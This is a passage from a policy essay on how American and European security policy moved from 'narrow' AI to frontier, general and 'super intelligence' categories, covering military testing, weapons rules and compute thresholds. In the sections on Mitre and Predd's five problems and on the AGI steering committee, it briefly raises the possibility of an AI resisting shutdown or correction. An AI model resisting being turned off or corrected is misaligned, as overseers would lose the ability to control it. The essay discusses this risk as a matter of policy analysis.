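It can still go wrong if an enemy paints the tanks or fights somewhere unexpected, but the testers know what they are trying to cover and can tell whether each answer is right.

Now suppose the Army wants to test a language model that its staff will use for drafting, coding and planning. The main difficulty is that nobody knows which prompts the model will receive, because its users decide that after the test is over. "Drafting" could mean writing a retirement speech or an order to move a brigade. The number of possible inputs matters less. A prompt of only 20 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, could take about 10^94 forms, but the number of possible pictures is larger still, and testers of the classifier cope because they know roughly which pictures it will receive.

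Grading is also harder. Two good officers would write different plans for the same operation, so there is no single correct plan to compare the model's with, and an expert has to read it. In long tasks, each step depends on the ones before. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of steps right will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time.

To be 95% confident that serious failures happen less than once in 1,000 tries, testers need about 3,000 tries without a serious failure. A computer can run 3,000 labelled pictures through a classifier in minutes. If a language model has 300 distinct uses, meeting that standard for each use takes 900,000 tries. If an expert spends ten minutes reading each result, the reading takes 150,000 hours, or about a year's work for 75 people. The results may no longer hold when a new model replaces the old one.

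Testers can instead sample the requests people actually make, which takes less work and gives a fair estimate of how often the model fails on the current mix. But a model that mostly drafts harmless emails will look very safe on average, even if it is bad at the one task in a million that could get people killed.

### From Task Force Lima to GenAI.mil

The Pentagon noticed the problem, and in August 2023 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI, which produces text, pictures or other content. The task force was part of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The CDAO announced that the task force would develop, evaluate, recommend and monitor generative AI tools across the department.

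Over 12 months, the task force analyzed hundreds of tasks that AI might improve and sorted them into 15 areas, the office's head, Radha Plumb, told reporters, according to DefenseScoop. Some areas were military, such as command and control, and others were administrative, such as financial management. In effect, the task force tried to define a general tool by a list of uses, as the 2020 principle calls for, but "command and control" is much too broad to count as an explicit, well-defined use.

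The CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) identified invented answers, security vulnerabilities, a lack of explainability and "limited test and evaluation techniques" as weaknesses of generative AI tools. It recommended that leaders use the tools only where they were well suited, that test teams join the pilot projects, and that testing continue after deployment. These measures suit a system whose uses nobody can list in advance. The summary also called for more flexible policies, though largely because rules designed for buying hardware and approving networks were too slow.

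Task Force Lima closed in December 2024. Its successor, described on the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page, was to run pilots in the areas the task force had identified.

A year later, the department went much further by launching GenAI.mil, a platform that began with a version of Google's Gemini, on December 9, 2025 (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). The administration had begun calling the Defense Department the Department of War that September. A memo told staff they could use the platform for tasks such as writing documents and doing research (Arroyo, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, 2025). ChatGPT and Grok followed (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). By September 2026, the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week, according to Graham (*GenAI.mil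 saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026).

"Writing documents" describes most of what a headquarters does. A department that gives everyone a language model and lets them work out what it is good for may learn a lot quickly, but it cannot say that it tested the model within defined uses unless it counts nearly all office work as a defined use.

In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy that made such testing harder still. The Department of War (2026) wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and it creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also tells staff that moving too slowly is a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". One of its seven leading projects will develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill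 chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). RAND's 2019 scheme had put office work and combat at opposite ends of a spectrum, but the strategy includes AI agents for both.

The case for speed is reasonable, because a rival may deploy better models first and a year-long test would describe a model that is already obsolete. But a 30-day limit leaves little time for the expert grading that a language model needs, so the department will depend heavily on automated tests, the developers' own results, and problems that appear in use.

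The strategy also orders officials to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. This can coexist with the 2020 principles' call for "explicit, well-defined uses", because the contract wording limits what a supplier may forbid and the department could still define and test each use itself. The strategy doesn't require the department to do so, and it neither repeats nor repeals the 2020 principles.

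The department has written separate rules for some uses. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, approved guidance on AI-assisted software development that took effect on September 8, 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Coding is one of the easier uses to govern this way because developers can run a program and see whether it works.

### Why the weapons directive held up

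The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012, before any of the reports that separated narrow from general AI. It revised the directive in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version an inadequate response to the dangers. It noted that the revision did not radically change the directive, although no radical change was needed to deal with language models.

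The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A missile is semi-autonomous if an officer picks out a particular formation of tanks for it to home in on, but autonomous if the officer sends it to look for any tank of a certain model, because a type of tank does not count as a specific target.

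This definition doesn't depend on how the weapon chooses its targets, so it covers weapons that use a simple sensor with a few rules, an image classifier or a language model. The robot sentry that JASON described, which can open fire on people who give the wrong password, qualifies if it does so without human approval, whether its AI is narrow or general.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. Some are exempt, such as supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a ship, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments or targets change substantially. Replacing a classifier with a language model would probably require one. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior".

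The directive applies only to weapon systems, and it excludes cyber capabilities and unarmed vehicles. Suppose a language model goes through intelligence reports and proposes 50 targets, and an officer with ten minutes to review them approves them all. The missiles count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review, because an operator selected the targets. The directive does not cover the language model, which is not a weapon, even though the model may have had far more influence on who died than the guidance system in any of the missiles.

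*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes closing this gap by treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This would cover the target list, but someone would have to decide where the chain starts, because an intelligence summary can also influence who gets shot.

Others already find the existing terms confusing. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the 2023 revision, pointed out that officials were applying the ethical principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a term nobody had defined. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them.

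The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, President Trump signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), a memorandum that ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, because AI was changing so fast. The forecasts and categories in the earlier defense reports would also have benefited from regular review.

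Congress may also write the review process into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would do so and add a register of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

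### Europe adds a category

The European Union had a similar problem with civilian AI, and its law shows more clearly how the problem was fixed. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems by "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider had in mind. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. It placed strict duties on "high-risk" purposes, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit or grading exams, and few or none on most others. A spam filter and a program that ranks job applicants might use the same kind of neural network, but only the ranking program would face the strict duties.

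A language model doesn't fit this scheme. Suppose a developer sells one for "generating text", which is not on the high-risk list, and a customer uses it to build a tool that ranks applicants. The strict duties would fall mainly on the customer, who did not train the model and may know little about its data or flaws. If the model is biased, a thousand customers have the same problem and none of them can fix the model itself.

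Negotiators for the EU member states put general-purpose systems into a draft in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The final act, agreed in December 2023 and in force since August 2024, keeps the list of purposes and adds duties for general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however their developers put them on the market. This definition fills the gap that the White House left in 2016. Like the Stanford definition of a foundation model, it covers GPT-3 without any need to argue about AGI.

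"Significant generality" is vague, and European officials have tried to make it measurable. The act's introductory text says that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data without human labels. That would include GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines instead require more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video. GPT-3 exceeds that compute threshold, but GPT-2 does not. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it exceeds the threshold, because it does just one thing.

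Developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, before most of the rules in the act's first draft, which had no category for general-purpose models. The act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027. The act originally scheduled most of the high-risk duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

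The act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A developer that also sells its model to the European public still has to comply, so an army that buys the same model benefits indirectly from the required testing. The act does not require any testing of a model that a defense ministry builds for its own use.

### Counting operations

In 2016, President Obama's White House expected fears of superintelligence to make almost no difference to near-term policy. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations, including planned ones, along with how they protected the models and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The European Union uses a lower threshold,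 and presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

Lawmakers chose computing power because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas tests of what a model can do have to wait until there is a model. The usual estimate for a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from how training works. For each token, the network multiplies each parameter by a signal and adds up the results, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so:

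6 × 175,000,000,000 × 300,000,000,000 ≈ 3.15 × 10^23

| Threshold | Operations | Where GPT-3 falls |
|---|---|---|
| European guideline for a general-purpose model | 10^23 | About 3 times above |
| European presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | About 32 times below |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | About 317 times below |

GPT-3, the model that made the label "narrow" hard to defend, would therefore count as general-purpose in Europe but fall far below the thresholds for dangerous models. This seems right, since GPT-3 was broad but not very capable. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk and below the American one.

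The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to its ability, and it becomes less reliable over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation), which gives it much of the large model's ability with far less computing power. A model can also do better on hard problems by working on them for longer after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. A fixed threshold will therefore miss a growing number of capable models, while still covering some large ones that are fairly harmless.

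The AI Act allows for some of this. The Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model below it based on the model's abilities or number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not dangerous. The Biden order had a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Such a model may be narrow, but it might help someone design a pathogen. The exception was sensible because a rule aimed only at the largest general models would have missed these models.

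American states have since adopted the federal threshold. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training, including later fine-tuning, takes more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2027, a state agency must consider each year whether the definitions need updating.

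New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition in its RAISE Act. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and addressed one of the loopholes by also covering models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that it be amended to bring it closer to California's, including the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also targets large frontier developers.

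A revenue test spares universities and start-ups the heaviest duties, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A small company with a very capable model would escape those duties, as would a well-funded laboratory with few sales so far.

### Was regulating by use the mistake?

The weapons directive is good evidence that governments should keep regulating uses of AI, not only models. It regulates by use, and it worked better for language models than the 2020 principles did, at least for weapons. The European rules on hiring also still make sense once an employer has set a model to rank applicants, because it makes little difference to a rejected applicant whether the software can also do other things.

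The directive's reviewers assess what a particular weapon will do once someone switches it on. The reliability principle and the 2021 European proposal instead relied on somebody defining a system's purpose in advance, and used that purpose to determine how much testing the system needed. It was safe to assume a purpose could be defined in advance when a program could do only one thing. The narrow category therefore caused much of the trouble, even in documents that never used the word "narrow", because it made a system and its use look like the same thing.

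Even perfect definitions would leave a gap in regulation by use, because a model can be dangerous, or worth stealing, before anyone has chosen a use for it. Rules about models can deal with this, but only if they apply early enough. The European definition excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, whereas California requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

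Rules about models have the opposite weakness, because they can miss harmful systems that fall below their compute thresholds. Training a standard image classifier takes less than a millionth of the compute in the European threshold for systemic risk, but a weapon that uses one can kill the wrong people. The trading algorithms that ruined Knight Capital would not have come close to any of these thresholds either. The separate parts of Drexler's comprehensive services would also fall below them if each was small enough. To cover both kinds of danger, a government needs rules for task-specific systems as well as rules about models.

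The state laws and the weapons directive still leave much of the American military's use of AI uncovered. The laws bind the companies that develop models, not the soldiers who use them, and the directive applies only to weapons, so neither covers a general model that helps plan a campaign. The June 2026 memorandum partly fills this gap. It requires AI for national security to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. It also defines robustness to include performance "outside intended operating conditions", which the 2020 principle on reliability did not require anyone to test. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard methods for testing AI by October 3, 2026, though they may keep those methods classified.

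## How did general AI and superintelligence enter security policy after 2022?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A year later, at a summit in Britain, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration (2023), which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in the most capable models. This was a milder version of a worry that JASON had dismissed in 2017, when it described talk of AI threatening humanity's survival as "at best uninformed".

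Some of the documents that followed define general AI, while others avoid the term. Some treat loss of control as a danger in itself, but others focus mainly on the risk that China will develop such systems first.

### "Frontier" replaces "general"

The Bletchley signatories avoided arguing about AGI by writing about "frontier" AI. They meant highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. They also included "specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", so the declaration no longer assumes that narrow systems are free of serious risk. This was a sensible addition, because a model that only designs proteins might help someone make a pathogen.

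President Biden made frontier AI a central category of American security policy on October 24, 2024, in the Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence. The memorandum does not define general AI. It defines a frontier AI model as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by public benchmarks or similar tests. Officials can apply this definition without deciding how close a model is to a human mind. The definition moves with the field, so GPT-3 would have qualified in 2020 but not in 2024. The drawback is that a model can stop being "frontier" even if it is no less dangerous than before.

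Biden ordered the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to seek developers' agreement to test at least two frontier models before release. The testers were to check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and whether they could act maliciously on their own or automate the development of other dangerous models. Such automation could be a first step toward the "intelligence explosion" that the Obama White House had discussed eight years earlier. Biden also wanted the government to help developers protect their models from foreign spies.

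By 2024, fears of superintelligence had some influence on near-term policy. Some AI systems were being tested for the ability to build their own successors, which there would be no reason to test in a narrow system such as an image classifier.

Allied militaries changed their policies less. NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024 to take account of generative AI, but kept its 2021 principles of responsible use. One of them requires AI applications to have "explicit, well-defined use cases", which creates the same difficulty as the Pentagon's 2020 principle on reliability.

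### A Manhattan Project

Four weeks after Biden's memorandum, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its annual report, MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted Congress to give AI, cloud and datacenter companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give the project its highest procurement rating, which obliges suppliers to fill the project's orders first. But it offered no specific investment strategies, according to *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024).

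The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, and added that they would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A machine that did everything about as well as an ordinary adult would meet the first standard but not the second, which is close to superintelligence. The difference matters for a program meant to acquire AGI because Congress would need a clear way to tell whether it had succeeded, as the Manhattan Project had in the detonation of a bomb.

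The recommendation does not mention loss of control. The commission argued that countries which exploit a new technology first can shift the balance of power, but its evidence that China was racing to AGI was thin. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and found broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China and little for regulating the AI industry. Mark Gubrud had written in 1997 about rivals of similar strength who are afraid to start late, and the commission used the same fear to argue for starting early.

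### Five problems that get in each other's way

Jim Mitre of RAND put a question to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. What would the government do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of "one million computer programmers, as capable as the top 1%"? In his testimony, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper of the same name that he and Joel Predd had published the month before. Their five problems are:

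- **Wonder weapons.** General AI might suddenly give one country a decisive advantage, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back.
- **Systemic shifts in power.** It might instead change the balance slowly, by altering what makes armies and economies strong.
- **Nonexperts with weapons of mass destruction.** A model could act as a patient tutor to someone who wants to make a pathogen but lacks the training.
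- **Artificial entities with agency.** People might come to depend on systems they don't understand, and in the extreme a system might resist being turned off because that would stop it from reaching its objective.
- **Instability.** Countries might take dangerous risks in a race for AGI, even if nobody ever builds it.

The list includes both loss of control and foreign rivals, which few earlier defense reports did. Mitre and Predd also point out that progress on one problem can make another worse. A crash program to get a wonder weapon first would add to instability. Releasing powerful models widely to keep an economic lead could put them in the hands of nonexperts.

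Their definition is loose. In a June 2025 talk for a program that supports the US military, summarized in SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Mitre described AGI as reaching or exceeding human ability "across a wide range of disciplines" and compared it to a team of geniuses. This is closer to the Congressional Research Service's "broad range of tasks" than to the commission's "every task". It may be enough for Mitre's purposes, because the million programmers would be a problem for the Senate even if they had no other abilities.

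By then, general AI had become an ordinary subject for security researchers. RAND, whose 2019 study for the Pentagon had declined to define AI at all, now has a permanent research center, the *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. RAND also commissioned a collection of papers with Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania center directed by Michael Horowitz, who had limited his own 2018 paper to narrow AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers, among other things, how dangerous the ambiguous period before AGI might be.

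Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for a bipartisan policy group. He considered human-level ability across a broad range of cognitive skills likely if existing trends continued. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a Canadian workshop, made a weaker claim about timing but firmly concluded that governments must prepare for a range of futures, including general AI or superintelligence within five years. This conclusion did not depend on showing that such an early arrival was likely. Older reports gave a likely date but did not discuss whether to prepare for an earlier one.

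### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, so this was not an outsider's intervention. They use "superintelligence" in the usual sense, and they argue roughly as follows:

1. A country that built a superintelligence first could dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would suffer too.
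2. The rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether it is going well or badly.
3. They probably can, because the largest AI projects need huge datacenters, a lot of power and many employees, and all of these are vulnerable.
4. No country can therefore expect to get away with an all-out bid.

They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A worried government would begin with spying. It could then secretly sabotage a training run, openly attack a datacenter's computers or power supply, and bomb the building only if all else failed.

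Under this argument, rivalry and loss of control are parts of the same problem, because even an American general who cares only about China has to worry about whether China can control what it builds. The argument also weighs against the commission's proposed Manhattan Project, since a giant government facility for building superintelligence would be hard to hide and China would have good reason to treat it as a threat.

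The weak point is knowing when to act, because sabotage has to come before the breakthrough, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see. Suppose one in 100 large training runs is about to produce a superintelligence, and a country's spies pick up warning signs in 90% of those runs and in 10% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 runs there would be 90 correct warnings and 990 false ones, so a government that acted on every warning would sabotage an ordinary run 11 times out of 12.

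One reply is that most of the proposed sabotage is fairly mild. A country can survive a month's delay to its chatbot, but it may not survive a mistaken nuclear launch. This reply covers the milder measures but not datacenter strikes, and the threat of those strikes is supposed to deter a country that has learned to protect itself from hackers.

In addition to deterrence, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to track advanced chips and guard model weights, much as they guard fissile material, and to make more chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan.

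### A committee for systems that do not exist yet

Congress wrote general AI into defense law in December 2025. Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. An earlier Senate bill, recorded in LegiPlex's *US Federal Senate Bill SB2604* (2025), had called for an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The final name omits "General", but the committee's duties refer to artificial general intelligence throughout.

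The full text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose members include the second-ranking officers of the services and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. They must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
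- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, from frontier models to chips that imitate neurons;
- assess what adversaries are doing, including any pursuit of AGI, and find ways to defend against it;
- plan how the department will adopt advanced AI, including how people will be able to override it.

This is a big change from 2020, when Congress read one sentence about general AI. The Obama White House had wanted officials to watch for milestones and report on them. A committee that must forecast AI's development "across multiple time horizons" is a reasonable way to do that.

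But the section does not define AGI. It does define "innovation ecosystem", and for "artificial intelligence" it refers to Congress's very broad five-part definition from 2018. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) instead uses IBM's definition of AGI as a hypothetical stage where AI can match or exceed people "across any task".

The gap could cause trouble. Under the Congressional Research Service's 2020 definition, the leading models of late 2026 are already general AI, and the committee is late. Under IBM's, they may never qualify if failing at a single task is enough to disqualify them. The phrase "more advanced than any existing" is also ambiguous. If it refers to systems that existed when the law passed, the Pentagon has probably been using some systems within the committee's scope for months. If it refers to systems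 that exist whenever the committee meets, each new model falls outside that duty on the day it appears. Read literally, the clause covers only systems that do not yet exist, whereas the old defense reports covered only existing ones.

The committee's duties on control are also rather modest. It must consider "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" and set guardrails that keep appropriate human decisions "to the extent practical". These duties cover a commander's ability to overrule a planning tool. They might also cover an AI that resists correction, but the text does not direct the members to consider that harder case.

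*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found no public sign by June 30, 2026, that the committee existed or had met. The law did not require the Pentagon to announce the committee, so it may have been set up without public notice. Senator Jim Banks had asked in March for a staff briefing on the plans. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget, and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. Busy members may send deputies who can draft a report but can't settle disagreements. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, so the public will see whether the members could define AGI. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

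Congress placed these provisions in a part of the act called "Cyberspace-Related Matters", as the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows. According to Lawfare, many of the act's provisions address current AI, while the steering committee is meant to plan for future systems. Another provision has the National Security Agency's AI Security Center write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other countries.

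### Everything becomes "super intelligence"

In June 2026 the administration still used the term "advanced" AI. That month's White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, recognized that advanced capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". President Trump then decided that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

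The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, signed on September 29, 2026, directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name* explains that the order changes the terminology without changing the law. "Super intelligence" covers whatever the existing federal definition of AI covers, and old regulations and contracts can stay as they are.

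That definition, in Title 15 of the US Code, describes machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". A spam filter therefore counts as super intelligence, but a machine far more capable than any person arguably does not if it has begun to choose its own objectives.

The Pentagon's AI office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November. It runs the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a project to find objects in drone video. The department told Military AI that existing programs would continue uninterrupted and gave no indication of a new role (*Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). Despite its name, the office appears to have no particular responsibility for superintelligence.

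The same is true so far of the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission is another of its heads, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Trump promised American dominance in AI but did not state the force's powers (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, The News International, 2026). The force is to consult AI developers, consumers, religious organizations and companies that run critical infrastructure, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026).

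The force has one substantial task, implementing an accord that six companies signed with Trump on the day of the renaming. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The commitments are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*), which could matter more than the name. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had to explain to readers of *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general.

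They will probably have to keep explaining it. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition and to advise whether the new term should replace "artificial intelligence" in statutes. If Congress agreed to a simple substitution, American law would use "super intelligence" for all AI, including fruit sorters, and would have no separate word for the superintelligence that worried Nick Bostrom. In 2018 officials knew what superintelligence meant and left it out of security policy. An official who now searches government documents for the word will find material on every kind of AI.

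### What became of "narrow"

Unlike the reports of 2018 to 2020, none of the main documents uses "narrow" to limit its subject. They differ in what they use instead.

| Document | Main category | Defines general AI? | Treats loss of control as a risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Frontier AI, including dangerous narrow systems | No | Yes |
| US memorandum, 2024 | Frontier AI | No | Partly, through tests for autonomous behavior |
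| US-China commission's recommendation, 2024 | AGI | Yes, in two conflicting ways | No |
| Mitre and Predd, 2025 | AGI | Loosely | Yes, as one of five problems |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Superintelligence | Defines superintelligence | Yes, as a reason for sabotage |
| Section 1535, 2025 | Advanced AI and AGI | No | Only as a question of human override |

The same defense act still reflects the older way of thinking. Section 1533 requires a team to build a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and to set the level of scrutiny by "ultimate use case-based risk". The framework is due in June 2027, and assessments of major systems are due by January 2028. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year, and systems used only for research or testing do not count. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems might have very few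 users. Excluding research and test systems makes sense for narrow AI, because a classifier is harmless until someone deploys it, but not for a model that could break into other networks during a test.

People who work on targeting still have a good reason to separate narrow tools from general ones. Suppose one program finds vehicles in drone video and a language model writes the summary that an officer reads. The video program may miss a tank in snow if its training data had no such images, while the language model may describe a tank that no source mentioned. Testers would look for these errors in different ways, and a report that called both programs "AI" (or "superintelligence") would make it harder to work out which had failed. Here "narrow" describes a component, as it did for the engineers who first used the word, and not what the whole system can do.

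### The case for slower change

Some of the strongest skeptics about superintelligence no longer base their skepticism on AI being narrow. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think people and organizations will change more slowly than the models, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

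They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks whose results people can check and how well it does on open-ended ones. In 2016, the White House used the word "chasm" for the gap between narrow and general AI. The newer gap exists within a single model, which may prove a theorem but give poor advice on whether to start a war. A military has reason to pay attention to this gap because it can't rerun a war to see which advice was better.

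The aircraft carrier, Horowitz's example, is a good precedent for their view of organizations, because the British invented it but others put it to better use. If general AI is similar, the commission is wrong to focus on acquiring it first, since a country that acquired it second but reorganized its armed forces sooner could end up ahead. Mitre and Predd allow for this in their second problem. The Pentagon's launch of GenAI.mil gave millions of people access to a model, which is a start, but it doesn't show that any headquarters works differently.

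The argument applies to some dangers better than others. A ministry may take ten years to reorganize around a new technology, but a small group of hackers can adopt it over a weekend. An AI system that resisted correction could also be dangerous before the organization around it had adapted. Slow institutions make threats like these worse, because it is the defenders who have to adapt.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks and want institutions reformed to provide it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made resilience central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The paper argues that a good place to defend against AI-written phishing emails is the email system, not the model that writes the text, because the model has no information about whether an ordinary-looking message is part of a fraud. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding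 AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that "normal" was not meant to trivialize the work of adapting. They wanted an alternative to the "superintelligence worldview", which they thought had come to dominate the discussion.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about what governments should do. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping the most dangerous models and chips away from rogue actors. Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions are hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and training a given capability keeps getting cheaper. They also think restrictions concentrate AI in a few companies, whose failures then affect everyone. A government can patch its software and guard model weights at the same time, but it has to choose between the two approaches when a developer asks to publish a powerful model's weights, because publication would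 give defenders and attackers the same tool and could not be reversed.
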